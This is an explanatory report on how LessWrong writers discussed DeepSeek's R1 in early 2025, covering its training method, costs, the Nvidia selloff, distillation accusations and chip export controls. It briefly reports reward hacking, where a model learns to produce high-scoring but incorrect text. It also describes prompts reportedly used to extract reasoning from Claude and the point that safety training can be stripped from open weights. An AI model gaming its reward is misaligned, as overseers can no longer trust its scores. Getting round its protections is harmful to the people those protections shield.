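# LessWrong and the DeepSeek shock, January to February 2025

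## What DeepSeek released and how the discussion began

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had introduced such models with o1 the previous September. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming and cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token. DeepSeek also published R1's trained parameters (making it an "open weights" model), so anyone with enough hardware could run or modify it. A week later the chip designer Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in one day.

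LessWrong is an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and much of the debate about AI safety happens there. Many of its regular writers expect AI to become more capable than people, possibly soon, and think nobody yet knows how to control such systems. Some of the plans they discussed for managing this relied on a few American companies keeping their lead, or on the scarcity of compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. A cheap Chinese model that anyone could download cast doubt on both assumptions.

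Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who cross-posts to the forum, wrote most of the long reviews. The day after R1's release, Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research group Timaeus, argued in a short comment that controlling AI through hardware was becoming much less workable. Alex Lintz, who works on AI governance, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a site grading AI companies on safety, joined the strategy debate that followed.

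### V3, the model underneath

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose language model from December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles at a time. It can do this because it uses a design called a mixture of experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that most layers of the network contain many small sub-networks, the experts. A router scores how well each expert matches the current token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. V3 therefore does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, although the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

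The router selects experts separately for each token, so they are only loosely like smaller models specialised in subjects such as maths or coding, the comparison made in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Alan Turing Institute, 2025). A router can also come to select a few experts too often, which wastes the others and the chips they occupy. The usual remedy is a training penalty for imbalance, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's score after every training step, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones.

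The engineers also saved computing resources by doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and compressing the record of earlier text that the model consults as it writes. They trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. They estimated the rental cost of the final run at $5.576 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. The Turing Institute's analysis traces the mixture-of-experts design to a 2020 Google translation system, and DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024.

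### The chips DeepSeek could buy

Nvidia made the H800 because of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best chips. The rules applied to a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the result to China as the H800. A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test, and the H800 was banned too. Nvidia's next version for China, the H20, had far less arithmetic power but plenty of fast memory, which suits running a model better than training one. So in January 2025 a Chinese company could legally buy an H20, but not an A100, H100, H800 or anything newer in Nvidia's main line. It could still use H800s bought before the ban.

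### R1-Zero

DeepSeek described its reasoning work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that it released with the model and later revised and expanded. The work began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which the engineers applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base, the version of V3 trained only to continue text. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers normally fine-tune a model on worked examples first, but DeepSeek skipped that stage because it hypothesised that human ways of solving a problem might narrow what the model tried.

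Each training step used 32 questions with checkable answers, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the attempt against test cases. Attempts earned a further reward for putting the working and the answer inside the right tags, but the content of the working was not scored.

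The algorithm that turned these scores into training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the sixteen attempts are right, ignoring the tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change them. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, the rewards do not differ and the question contributes nothing. The older standard algorithm needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, but GRPO does not.

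DeepSeek also did not use a learned reward model, a neural network that scores answers in place of a fixed rule. Its engineers had found that in long training runs a model learns to produce text that scores well without being correct, a failure known as reward hacking. Outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on more complex methods, such as a network that grades every step of the working, or a tree search over possible next steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither succeeded. The computer scientist Sasha Rush, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his first long review, *On DeepSeek's r1*, called the remaining method "Guess and Check".

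On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its written reasoning grew longer without anyone asking for length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The paper highlights an "aha moment" in which the model breaks off and restarts a calculation. Mowshowitz was less impressed. He argued that base models learn from text full of the usual problem-solving strategies, so rewarding right answers should bring those strategies out. The revised paper partly supports him, as DeepSeek acknowledges in it that V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of written-out reasoning.

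### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To get a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

1. The engineers collected a few thousand long workings from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, had people and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
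2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language: the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
3. They had the resulting model answer a large set of questions several times over and kept only correct answers, about 600,000 in all. To these they added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
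4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed the automatic checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and the reasoning part of R1 without a learned judge, but it did use learned judges elsewhere in R1's training. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, argues that fixed rules came first because they were the safe way to establish a fragile skill, and that preferences could be added once the skill was solid.

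DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists the 7-billion-parameter version at 55.5% on the AIME, where GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 9.3% in DeepSeek's tests. It took a large model to discover the skill, but small models could then learn it from examples with little compute. The survey reports that when DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 47.0%, while a distilled model less than half that size reached 69.7%.

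### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

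The o1 figures come from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The two models do about equally well on tasks where a program can check the answer and where DeepSeek had focused its training. o1 does better on other tasks, and much better on factual recall.

Mowshowitz reached a similar ranking from using R1, other people's tests and the paper. He put R1 "a notch below o1", and further behind o1 Pro, the costlier version of o1, and OpenAI's forthcoming o3 models. When he gave it a game-theory puzzle that another user said it had solved, it reasoned in circles, briefly switched to Chinese and got the answer wrong three times. He took its constant self-checking as a sign that it made elementary mistakes often enough for checking to be worthwhile. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reported the same early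 consensus, that R1 was mostly less capable than o1 but well ahead of everything else on many reasoning tasks. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, rated R1 higher. By 24 January it was tied with o1 for first place, after the site corrected for style.

Mowshowitz most liked R1's visible chain of thought, which o1 hid. He often found it more useful than the answer because it showed him where the model had misread his prompt. He was also impressed by the price. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1. He first reduced the price advantage from thirty-fold to about ten-fold, reasoning that R1's users also pay for the chain of thought. A reader pointed out that OpenAI charges for o1's hidden chain of thought too, so the thirty-fold figure stands.

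### What worried Mowshowitz

His main argument about risk was that if a developer can turn a base model like V3 into a reasoning model like R1 quickly and for little money, then publishing the base model's weights in effect publishes the reasoning model too. He put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $2–3 million, based on an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude. The revised paper gives $294,000 for R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data together, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. His estimate was seven to ten times too high, and the lower cost strengthens his argument.

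Mowshowitz added that nobody can recall published weights and that anyone can strip out the safety training. DeepSeek's paper likewise warns that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections. He thought the only working defence was that R1 was not yet capable enough to do the worst things, and he did not expect that to last. He also noticed that DeepSeek had trained for helpfulness and harmlessness but set no separate target for honesty.

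Even so, Mowshowitz's advice was "Don't Panic". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had written that China had roughly caught up. Mowshowitz thought that went too far, though he agreed the American lead was smaller than he had believed and that a strategy relying on it was fragile. He saw little reason to change the near-term agenda, which for him meant learning more about what the large laboratories were training and laying the groundwork for cooperation with China.

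He was openly unsure whether more compute alone would take the method much further. R1's written reasoning read to him like that of an ordinary person thinking quickly, and he took this as weak evidence that it would not. By May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* listed OpenAI's o4-mini at 93.4% on the same AIME. That score shows that reasoning models had room to improve, but not whether the gain came from more compute or better methods.

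### The order of events

- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek released V3. Mowshowitz reviewed it on 31 December.
- 11 January 2025: DeepSeek's phone app came out, to little notice.
- 20 January: DeepSeek released R1. Hoogland's post followed a day later. On 21 January President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, as *DeepSeek unstacked* recounts.
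- The same week: Mowshowitz posted *On DeepSeek's r1*, which mentions Stargate as that week's news.
- 25–26 January: over the weekend the app climbed to first place in Apple's US store.
- 27 January: technology shares fell, Nvidia's most of all. Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call".
- 29 January: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday* belongs to the same day, going by its title. So does ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which argued that R1-Zero was the more important of the two models.
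- After Amodei's essay: Mowshowitz replied to it in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, and the argument ran on into February.

The public noticed R1 about a week after specialists did. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom Mowshowitz quotes in *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*, did not think R1 was generally better than o1. But it was free, and he suspected that many people who had used only weaker free chatbots were using a reasoning model for the first time.

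By the end of January OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of distilling o1. Mowshowitz found the complaint funny and thought OpenAI could do nothing about it. In its revised paper, DeepSeek concedes only that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may therefore have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding any such answers on purpose in the final phase of that training.

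## What the $5.6 million figure meant, and whether the market read it correctly

The case against Nvidia that spread over the last weekend of January was that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for about $6 million, so most of the billions American companies were spending on chips was wasted, and Nvidia's sales would soon fall. This argument depended on what the $6 million had paid for.

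### Where the number comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows the calculation in a table. DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips spent on each stage of training and multiplied them by $2, its assumed price for renting one chip for an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
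| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours fit the other published details. Spread over 2,048 chips, they come to 57 days. An outsider can also check them against the arithmetic the model needed. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the pre-training hours, that works out to about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its speed in 8-bit. That is a believable rate for a large training run. The check depends on the token count, though, and Amodei noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that anyone can verify the model's size, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens.

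Besides earlier research and test runs, the total leaves out salaries, the cost of assembling the data, and the purchase of the chips, since DeepSeek trained on its own cluster and used the rental price only for accounting. At $25,000 each, a price for the H100 in a comparison that Mowshowitz quoted, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million, excluding networking, buildings and electricity. The total also leaves out the training of an earlier model in the R1 series, from which the engineers distilled reasoning skills during V3's post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training cannot have covered that model's training.

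R1's own training cost another $294,000, which brings the total for the base model and R1 to about $5.9 million. DeepSeek first published the R1 cost in September 2025, when *Nature* printed Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported the figure alongside Altman's 2023 remark that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. The two figures are hardly comparable, because the $294,000 excludes the cost of training the base model and Altman's phrase could cover more than one final run.

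### What the whole operation cost

Mowshowitz accepted the number but objected to how people used it. Until he saw better evidence, he would believe that DeepSeek had done the training run on H800s for about $5.5 million. He put the full cost orders of magnitude higher. Dean Ball, a policy writer he quoted at length, called the figure a marginal cost, meaning what one more run costs a company that already has the cluster and the staff.

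Others whom Mowshowitz quoted tried to estimate the costs that the $5.6 million figure left out. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought a year of running DeepSeek might cost close to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion. Nabeel Qureshi, another commentator, guessed that the company had spent over $1 billion on chips alone. These were outsiders' estimates, but they were all far higher than $5.6 million. Bank of America also called the claim "misleading" because it omitted research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

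People inside the industry made the same mistake as investors. An anonymous post, apparently by a Meta employee, described managers who dreaded defending an AI division in which dozens of "leaders" each earned more than V3 had cost to train. That compares an annual salary with the cost of renting compute for one training run. Mowshowitz agreed that Meta's AI division should panic, but his reason was that DeepSeek had built a better open model. He suggested that Meta ask what the same methods would produce with $5.5 billion of compute.

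### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei disputed the claim that American models cost "billions" to train. He said Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that he considered better than V3. If so, DeepSeek had spent several times less than Anthropic, but nowhere near a thousand times less.

He then argued that a saving of this size was due anyway. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing. A 2020 paper by his team had put the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68-fold a year. Amodei guessed that the rate was now about fourfold, which gives:

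cost of matching a model after *t* years = original cost ÷ 4ᵗ

If a model cost $30 million, for example, Amodei's trend implies that a developer could match it a year later for $7.5 million. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by the equivalent of a factor of two in training cost, so a model of V3's quality should have cost $3.75 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, which in this example is slightly expensive for V3's date, and this is what Amodei meant by calling DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

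"At best" is too strong. If the original model cost $50 million, the same calculation predicts $6.25 million, which makes V3 a little cheaper than the trend. Amodei also described V3 as close to American models that were 7–10 months older, not a full year. With a gap of eight and a half months, the $30 million example predicts $5.6 million, exactly what DeepSeek reported, but the exact match is a coincidence because the $30 million is an invented figure. With that shorter gap, any starting cost from $20 million to $50 million gives a prediction within a factor of two of the reported number. So V3 was roughly on trend, if Amodei's inputs are right.

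All of those inputs come from Amodei, who runs a competing company, did not give Sonnet's exact cost, and offered the fourfold rate as a guess. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry, found some support for them. Researchers at leading American AI companies, which also compete with DeepSeek, told him that its results were within the range they expected from ordinary progress. Amodei did think it was new that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

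Amodei's figures puzzled a LessWrong reader, who asked under the forum's copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, why projections of Nvidia's revenue ran into trillions if near-frontier models cost $10–100 million. The essay gives much of the answer. A company uses most of its chips for research, failed attempts and larger models that are not ready. If DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips, as one report said, V3's final run used about 4% of them. Amodei also expected single training runs to reach billions of dollars. Developers need chips to serve their users as well.

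### What cheap models did to profits

Lovely drew a conclusion that Amodei had not spelled out. If American companies already had efficiencies like DeepSeek's, their much higher prices must have included healthy profit margins, and DeepSeek had just undercut those prices. He expected prices to fall but not costs, because the companies had already made the savings. He took OpenAI's quick release of o3-mini, at roughly double DeepSeek's price, as a sign that OpenAI saw the threat. He thought this was bad for companies that only sell models, and good for companies such as Microsoft and Meta that use AI to improve other products.

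The inference is plausible, but the size of the margin is unknown. Amodei's figures concern training, but the price of a token also has to cover the cost of running the model, which OpenAI had not published for o1. Amodei did say that the same improvements make models cheaper to run. Investors in private companies were not alarmed. Lovely pointed out that in the week of the selloff, SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation near $300 billion, almost double that of the previous October.

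### The suspicion about 50,000 H100s

Some people thought DeepSeek was lying about its hardware. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, claimed that the company had trained on banned H100s, and many people repeated a figure of 50,000 H100s. Amodei used it in interviews, then corrected himself in a footnote to his essay. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported 50,000 chips of Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s.

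Mowshowitz did not believe that DeepSeek had trained on H100s, though he trusted that Hammond was sincere. He did not rule out deception by DeepSeek, which had a strong motive to lie about its costs and methods, and he ridiculed a defender of the company who thought it would never lie.

The accusation has less to do with the $5.6 million than both sides assumed. The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower data exchange, so a secret run on H100s would have needed a broadly similar number of chip-hours and cost about the same, though it would have raised serious questions about the export controls. The number of chips DeepSeek had matters more to the argument about money. Amodei valued 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, which supports the high estimates of DeepSeek's total spending as a company.

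Later disclosures favour DeepSeek's account, though they come from DeepSeek itself. In the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the company says it trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours, which matches the chip-hours in its cost table. It also says it used A100s for experiments on a smaller model. Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls. None of this rules out DeepSeek owning H100s, and Amodei thought it very likely that some of the company's chips had been smuggled.

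### The suspicion that DeepSeek copied o1

The second accusation was that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Microsoft made it shortly after the release, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" for it, while Amodei took no position.

Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had probably broken OpenAI's terms of service, but that "theft" was almost certainly the wrong word. DeepSeek had explained how it trained both V3 and R1. R1 copied o1 only in the looser sense that OpenAI had shown such a model was possible and DeepSeek had followed quickly. He was sure that V3, which he found more impressive, was not distilled from another model. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it.

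According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told referees during peer review at Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, whatever its base model had picked up from the web. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so nobody could check this directly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but other laboratories' results with DeepSeek's method suggested to him that it worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

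OpenAI renewed the accusations in more detail in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. It alleged that DeepSeek staff had used third-party services to get round its access restrictions and had continued to collect its models' outputs over the previous year. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2026) that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

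Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed eleven days later. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would provide reasoning even if the model's original chain of thought was hidden. Others had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's total was small compared with the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, another Chinese company, but it was still large enough to be useful, since a group at Berkeley had made a reasoning model in January 2025 with only 17,000 examples.

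Just Security, a law and policy site, concluded from these disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later Chinese models, but the evidence for R1 is much thinner, because Anthropic's post concerns Claude and does not mention R1, and OpenAI's new details concern the year after R1's release. FDD adds that distillation would contradict DeepSeek's claim of low training costs. Distillation would not change the number of chip-hours DeepSeek used, but it would mean that OpenAI had borne part of the cost and that a developer with no model to copy might have to spend more.

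### The selloff

Nvidia closed about 17% lower on Monday 27 January, the largest one-day loss of market value for any stock up to then. Apple closed 3.2% higher. On Tuesday Nvidia gained 8.8%, recovering a little over two-fifths of the loss.

By then R1 had been public for a week. When Hoogland wrote that hardware controls were becoming less workable, one commenter replied that stock and prediction markets had hardly moved since the release, and saw this as a reason not to get carried away. The day after the crash, the commenter retracted that part, writing that events had proved it "almost embarrassingly incorrect".

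Another commenter thought the retraction premature. News had broken late on Monday that President Trump was threatening tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made, and the commenter suggested that traders might have been reacting to a leak earlier in the day. Someone replied by asking why, in that case, Apple shares had risen, since Apple also depends on Taiwanese chips, and judged DeepSeek the better explanation, "as illogical as it is". Yudkowsky favoured the leak explanation. He wrote on X that people who had bought Nvidia shares as the price fell had lost out to insiders with political access.

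Mowshowitz was fairly confident that insider trading was not the main cause. Trump had made similar tariff threats before, so investors already knew part of the news, and Nvidia's price did not move when the announcement came. The lack of movement is weak evidence, because the price would also have stayed still if the news had fully leaked beforehand. Tuesday's recovery is harder to explain by tariffs, since the threat still stood. DeepSeek also explains Apple's rise better than tariffs do. Apple did not depend on having its own frontier model, and Mowshowitz noted that it could now put small distilled versions of R1 on its phones.

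If DeepSeek caused the fall, investors took a week to react. Mowshowitz attributed the timing to the app's sudden popularity that weekend. He thought the mood then turned against American technology in general, and that investors who had bought Nvidia with borrowed money had to sell as it fell. Matt Levine, a financial columnist, reportedly thought a long article by Jeffrey Emanuel might have set off the fall. The article argued that competitors could erode Nvidia's advantages. A LessWrong reader who knew some of its subjects found those parts vague and often wrong. Mowshowitz took the point about competition seriously but rejected Emanuel's further claim that the industry had bought far too much compute.

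### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Mowshowitz believed Nvidia's share price had moved in the wrong direction, and he bought more shares that day. Amodei called the fall "baffling". Both expected cheaper AI to increase spending on compute. This is the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total spending on it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also invoked it that day.

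If the cost of a task falls to a tenth, total spending rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Mowshowitz expected them to, because reasoning models give better answers with more compute, and any company racing to build the best model would combine DeepSeek's methods with all the chips it could get. Amodei likewise argued that developers would put the savings from cheaper training into smarter models, because those are worth so much more.

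Mowshowitz accepted that the argument fails if AI is close to a ceiling, because people would then have a fixed set of uses for it and efficiency would only make those uses cheaper. One person he quoted objected instead that efficient models might soon run on everyone's laptop and need few Nvidia chips. Mowshowitz replied that R1 was far too large for that, and that people who wanted the best results would still need powerful hardware. He also thought Nvidia could sell every chip it made at the prices it charged in either case.

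The early signs supported him. Lovely cited a SemiAnalysis report that the price of renting an H100 had "exploded" after V3 came out and had not eased after R1. When he wrote in February, Nvidia's shares were down only 1% on the month. Lovely still saw a danger for Nvidia, since demand might grow while the profit on each chip shrank. For the quarter ending in October 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion, up 62% from a year earlier, and its gross margin had slipped only from about 75% to about 73%.

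Chip buyers had not cut back, so the investors who sold were wrong about demand for chips, at least over those nine months. Nvidia's results are weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because they do not show why demand grew. Companies might have bought just as many chips if DeepSeek had never released anything, because larger training runs kept producing better models.

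## Whether restricting chips could still work

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Chips are easier to control than software because only a few companies can make advanced ones, and a chip can't be copied like a file. Export controls limit China's access to these chips. Compute thresholds apply more generally, placing duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. Both policies assume that building a highly capable model takes a large number of chips, and R1 led some people to doubt that assumption.

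### The case that R1 weakened compute governance

Hoogland made this case the day after the release. He wrote that reasoning had turned out to be simple to train, since DeepSeek had managed it by guessing and checking. It also fitted into small models. A distilled version of R1 with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics benchmarks. He took this as a sign of "a large parameter overhang", meaning that models of a given size can hold far more skill than developers had trained into them.

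Hoogland concluded that capabilities would spread by default. Many AI governance proposals assumed that the need for compute would limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to a few developers. He instead expected advanced capabilities to end up in small models on ordinary hardware, where chip restrictions could hardly reach them. He granted that training needed industrial compute for now, but doubted that anyone could contain what came after.

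His evidence about the small distilled model has held up. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the model scored 52.3% on the 2024 AIME in an independent test, close to DeepSeek's own figure of 55.5%. The model DeepSeek started from scored 20.7%. On the 2025 AIME, held after the release, the distilled model scored 39.0% and the starting model 8.7%, so the distilled model had not simply memorised old questions.

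Mowshowitz added an even cheaper example, Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the University of California, Berkeley. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), the team collected worked solutions from QwQ, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and threw out those with wrong answers. It then fine-tuned an ordinary Alibaba model on about 17,000 examples. The fine-tuning took 19 hours on eight H100s, which cost about $450 to rent. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, slightly above the 40.0% of o1-preview, OpenAI's first public version of o1.

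Sky-T1 came out before R1. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) is dated 15 January, five days before R1's release, so Mowshowitz was wrong to describe Sky-T1 as an application of DeepSeek's techniques made two weeks after R1. (The article also says Sky-T1 beat o1, but the team compared it only with the weaker o1-preview.) Copying a reasoning model was therefore already cheap before R1, and R1 then gave people a better model to copy.

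The $450 also covers only the last step of training. Alibaba had already paid to train both QwQ and Sky-T1's base model. Sky-T1 still scored below QwQ on the AIME. The method did little for smaller models. When NovaSky tried it on a 14-billion-parameter model, a coding score rose only from 42.6% to 46.3%. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did much better, perhaps because DeepSeek trained it on almost fifty times as many examples.

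Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people had overlooked those examples more than anything else about R1. He pointed out in *Import AI 397* that 800,000 of them had been enough to turn ordinary models into reasoning models. Anyone who wanted to control AI would therefore have to guard the written reasoning of strong models as well as the chips. OpenAI had guarded its own by hiding o1's chain of thought, but this no longer helped much after R1, because anyone could download the model and generate as many examples as they liked. A reader replying to Hoogland's comment suggested regulating data generation instead, but R1's release had made that impractical for the same reason.

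Lintz was more cautious. In *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025), a post on how people in AI safety should change their plans, he made only a "small update" against compute governance and still called it "a very important lever". He thought AGI might arrive before export controls had much effect. He also thought China might already have enough chips to build AGI, though he was much less sure it had enough for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. His first reason depends mostly on when AGI arrives, and it would have applied even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

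### The case that compute still mattered

One reply to Hoogland was that people with the same weights are not equally powerful. A reasoning model gives better answers when it has more compute to think with, and an organisation with more chips can run more copies. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that free weights distribute power "to the compute rich". He thought cheap training made the concentration of compute matter even more. Mowshowitz did not go that far, but agreed that this concentration would matter a lot wherever strong AI was involved.

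This reply works better for some dangers than for others. Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers writing about DeepSeek in late January, separated uses that need AI at scale, such as mass surveillance, from uses by a single person. A chip shortage can hold back a surveillance system, but it does little against someone who wants one good answer about how to make a weapon. Hoogland's worry about containment applies most strongly to that person.

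Another commenter questioned how far the method would go. Programs that can check an answer exist mainly for mathematics and code, and the commenter saw no clear sign that skill at these problems was turning into general ability. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper partly supports this doubt, describing it as an open challenge to scale up the method for tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists.

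The same commenter noted that the limit to checkable tasks affects only how a developer makes the training data, not how cheaply others can copy the result. He estimated DeepSeek's 800,000 examples at 1–10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what a base model is usually trained on. If someone found a way to produce equally good examples of general reasoning, others might copy those just as cheaply. Someone else was puzzled that R1 was unusually good at creative writing, which no program can score. Others suggested that DeepSeek's light fine-tuning, or the writing examples it had taken from V3, might explain this. So the limit was a reason to expect slower spread, but not a permanent barrier.

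### Compute thresholds

Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that the earlier talk of limiting open models by a compute threshold had been "Silicon Valley hubris". The numbers give him some support. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American figure and a third of the European one. (Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1.)

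Mowshowitz still defended compute thresholds. He argued that DeepSeek had found a more efficient way to use compute, but that the same methods with more compute would have produced a better model. The strongest models would therefore still be the ones that used the most compute, and a threshold would still cover them.

That is a good argument for using a threshold to find the frontier, but a weaker one for using a fixed threshold to find dangerous models, because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. If it falls fourfold a year, the rate Amodei guessed for costs, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after about 20 months. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold and cover many more developers, or exempt models with abilities that once worried them. Distillation makes this harder, since a small model can learn skills that only a large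 one could discover.

### The case that export controls were working

Supporters of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips, and quoted its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and that using data less efficiently doubled this to four times. Even Ball, who was sceptical of the controls, did not think R1 showed that they were failing.

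The more important argument was about timing. Heim and Huang dated the first real restrictions to October 2023 because the H800 had been legal until then and did DeepSeek's work about as well as an H100. Data centres built before that date were still running. The controls would start to hurt when Chinese companies had to replace or expand those data centres, while American companies were building sites with hundreds of thousands of chips. Hammond also expected the controls to become a real constraint only in 2025 and 2026, since the industry was barely one chip generation into them.

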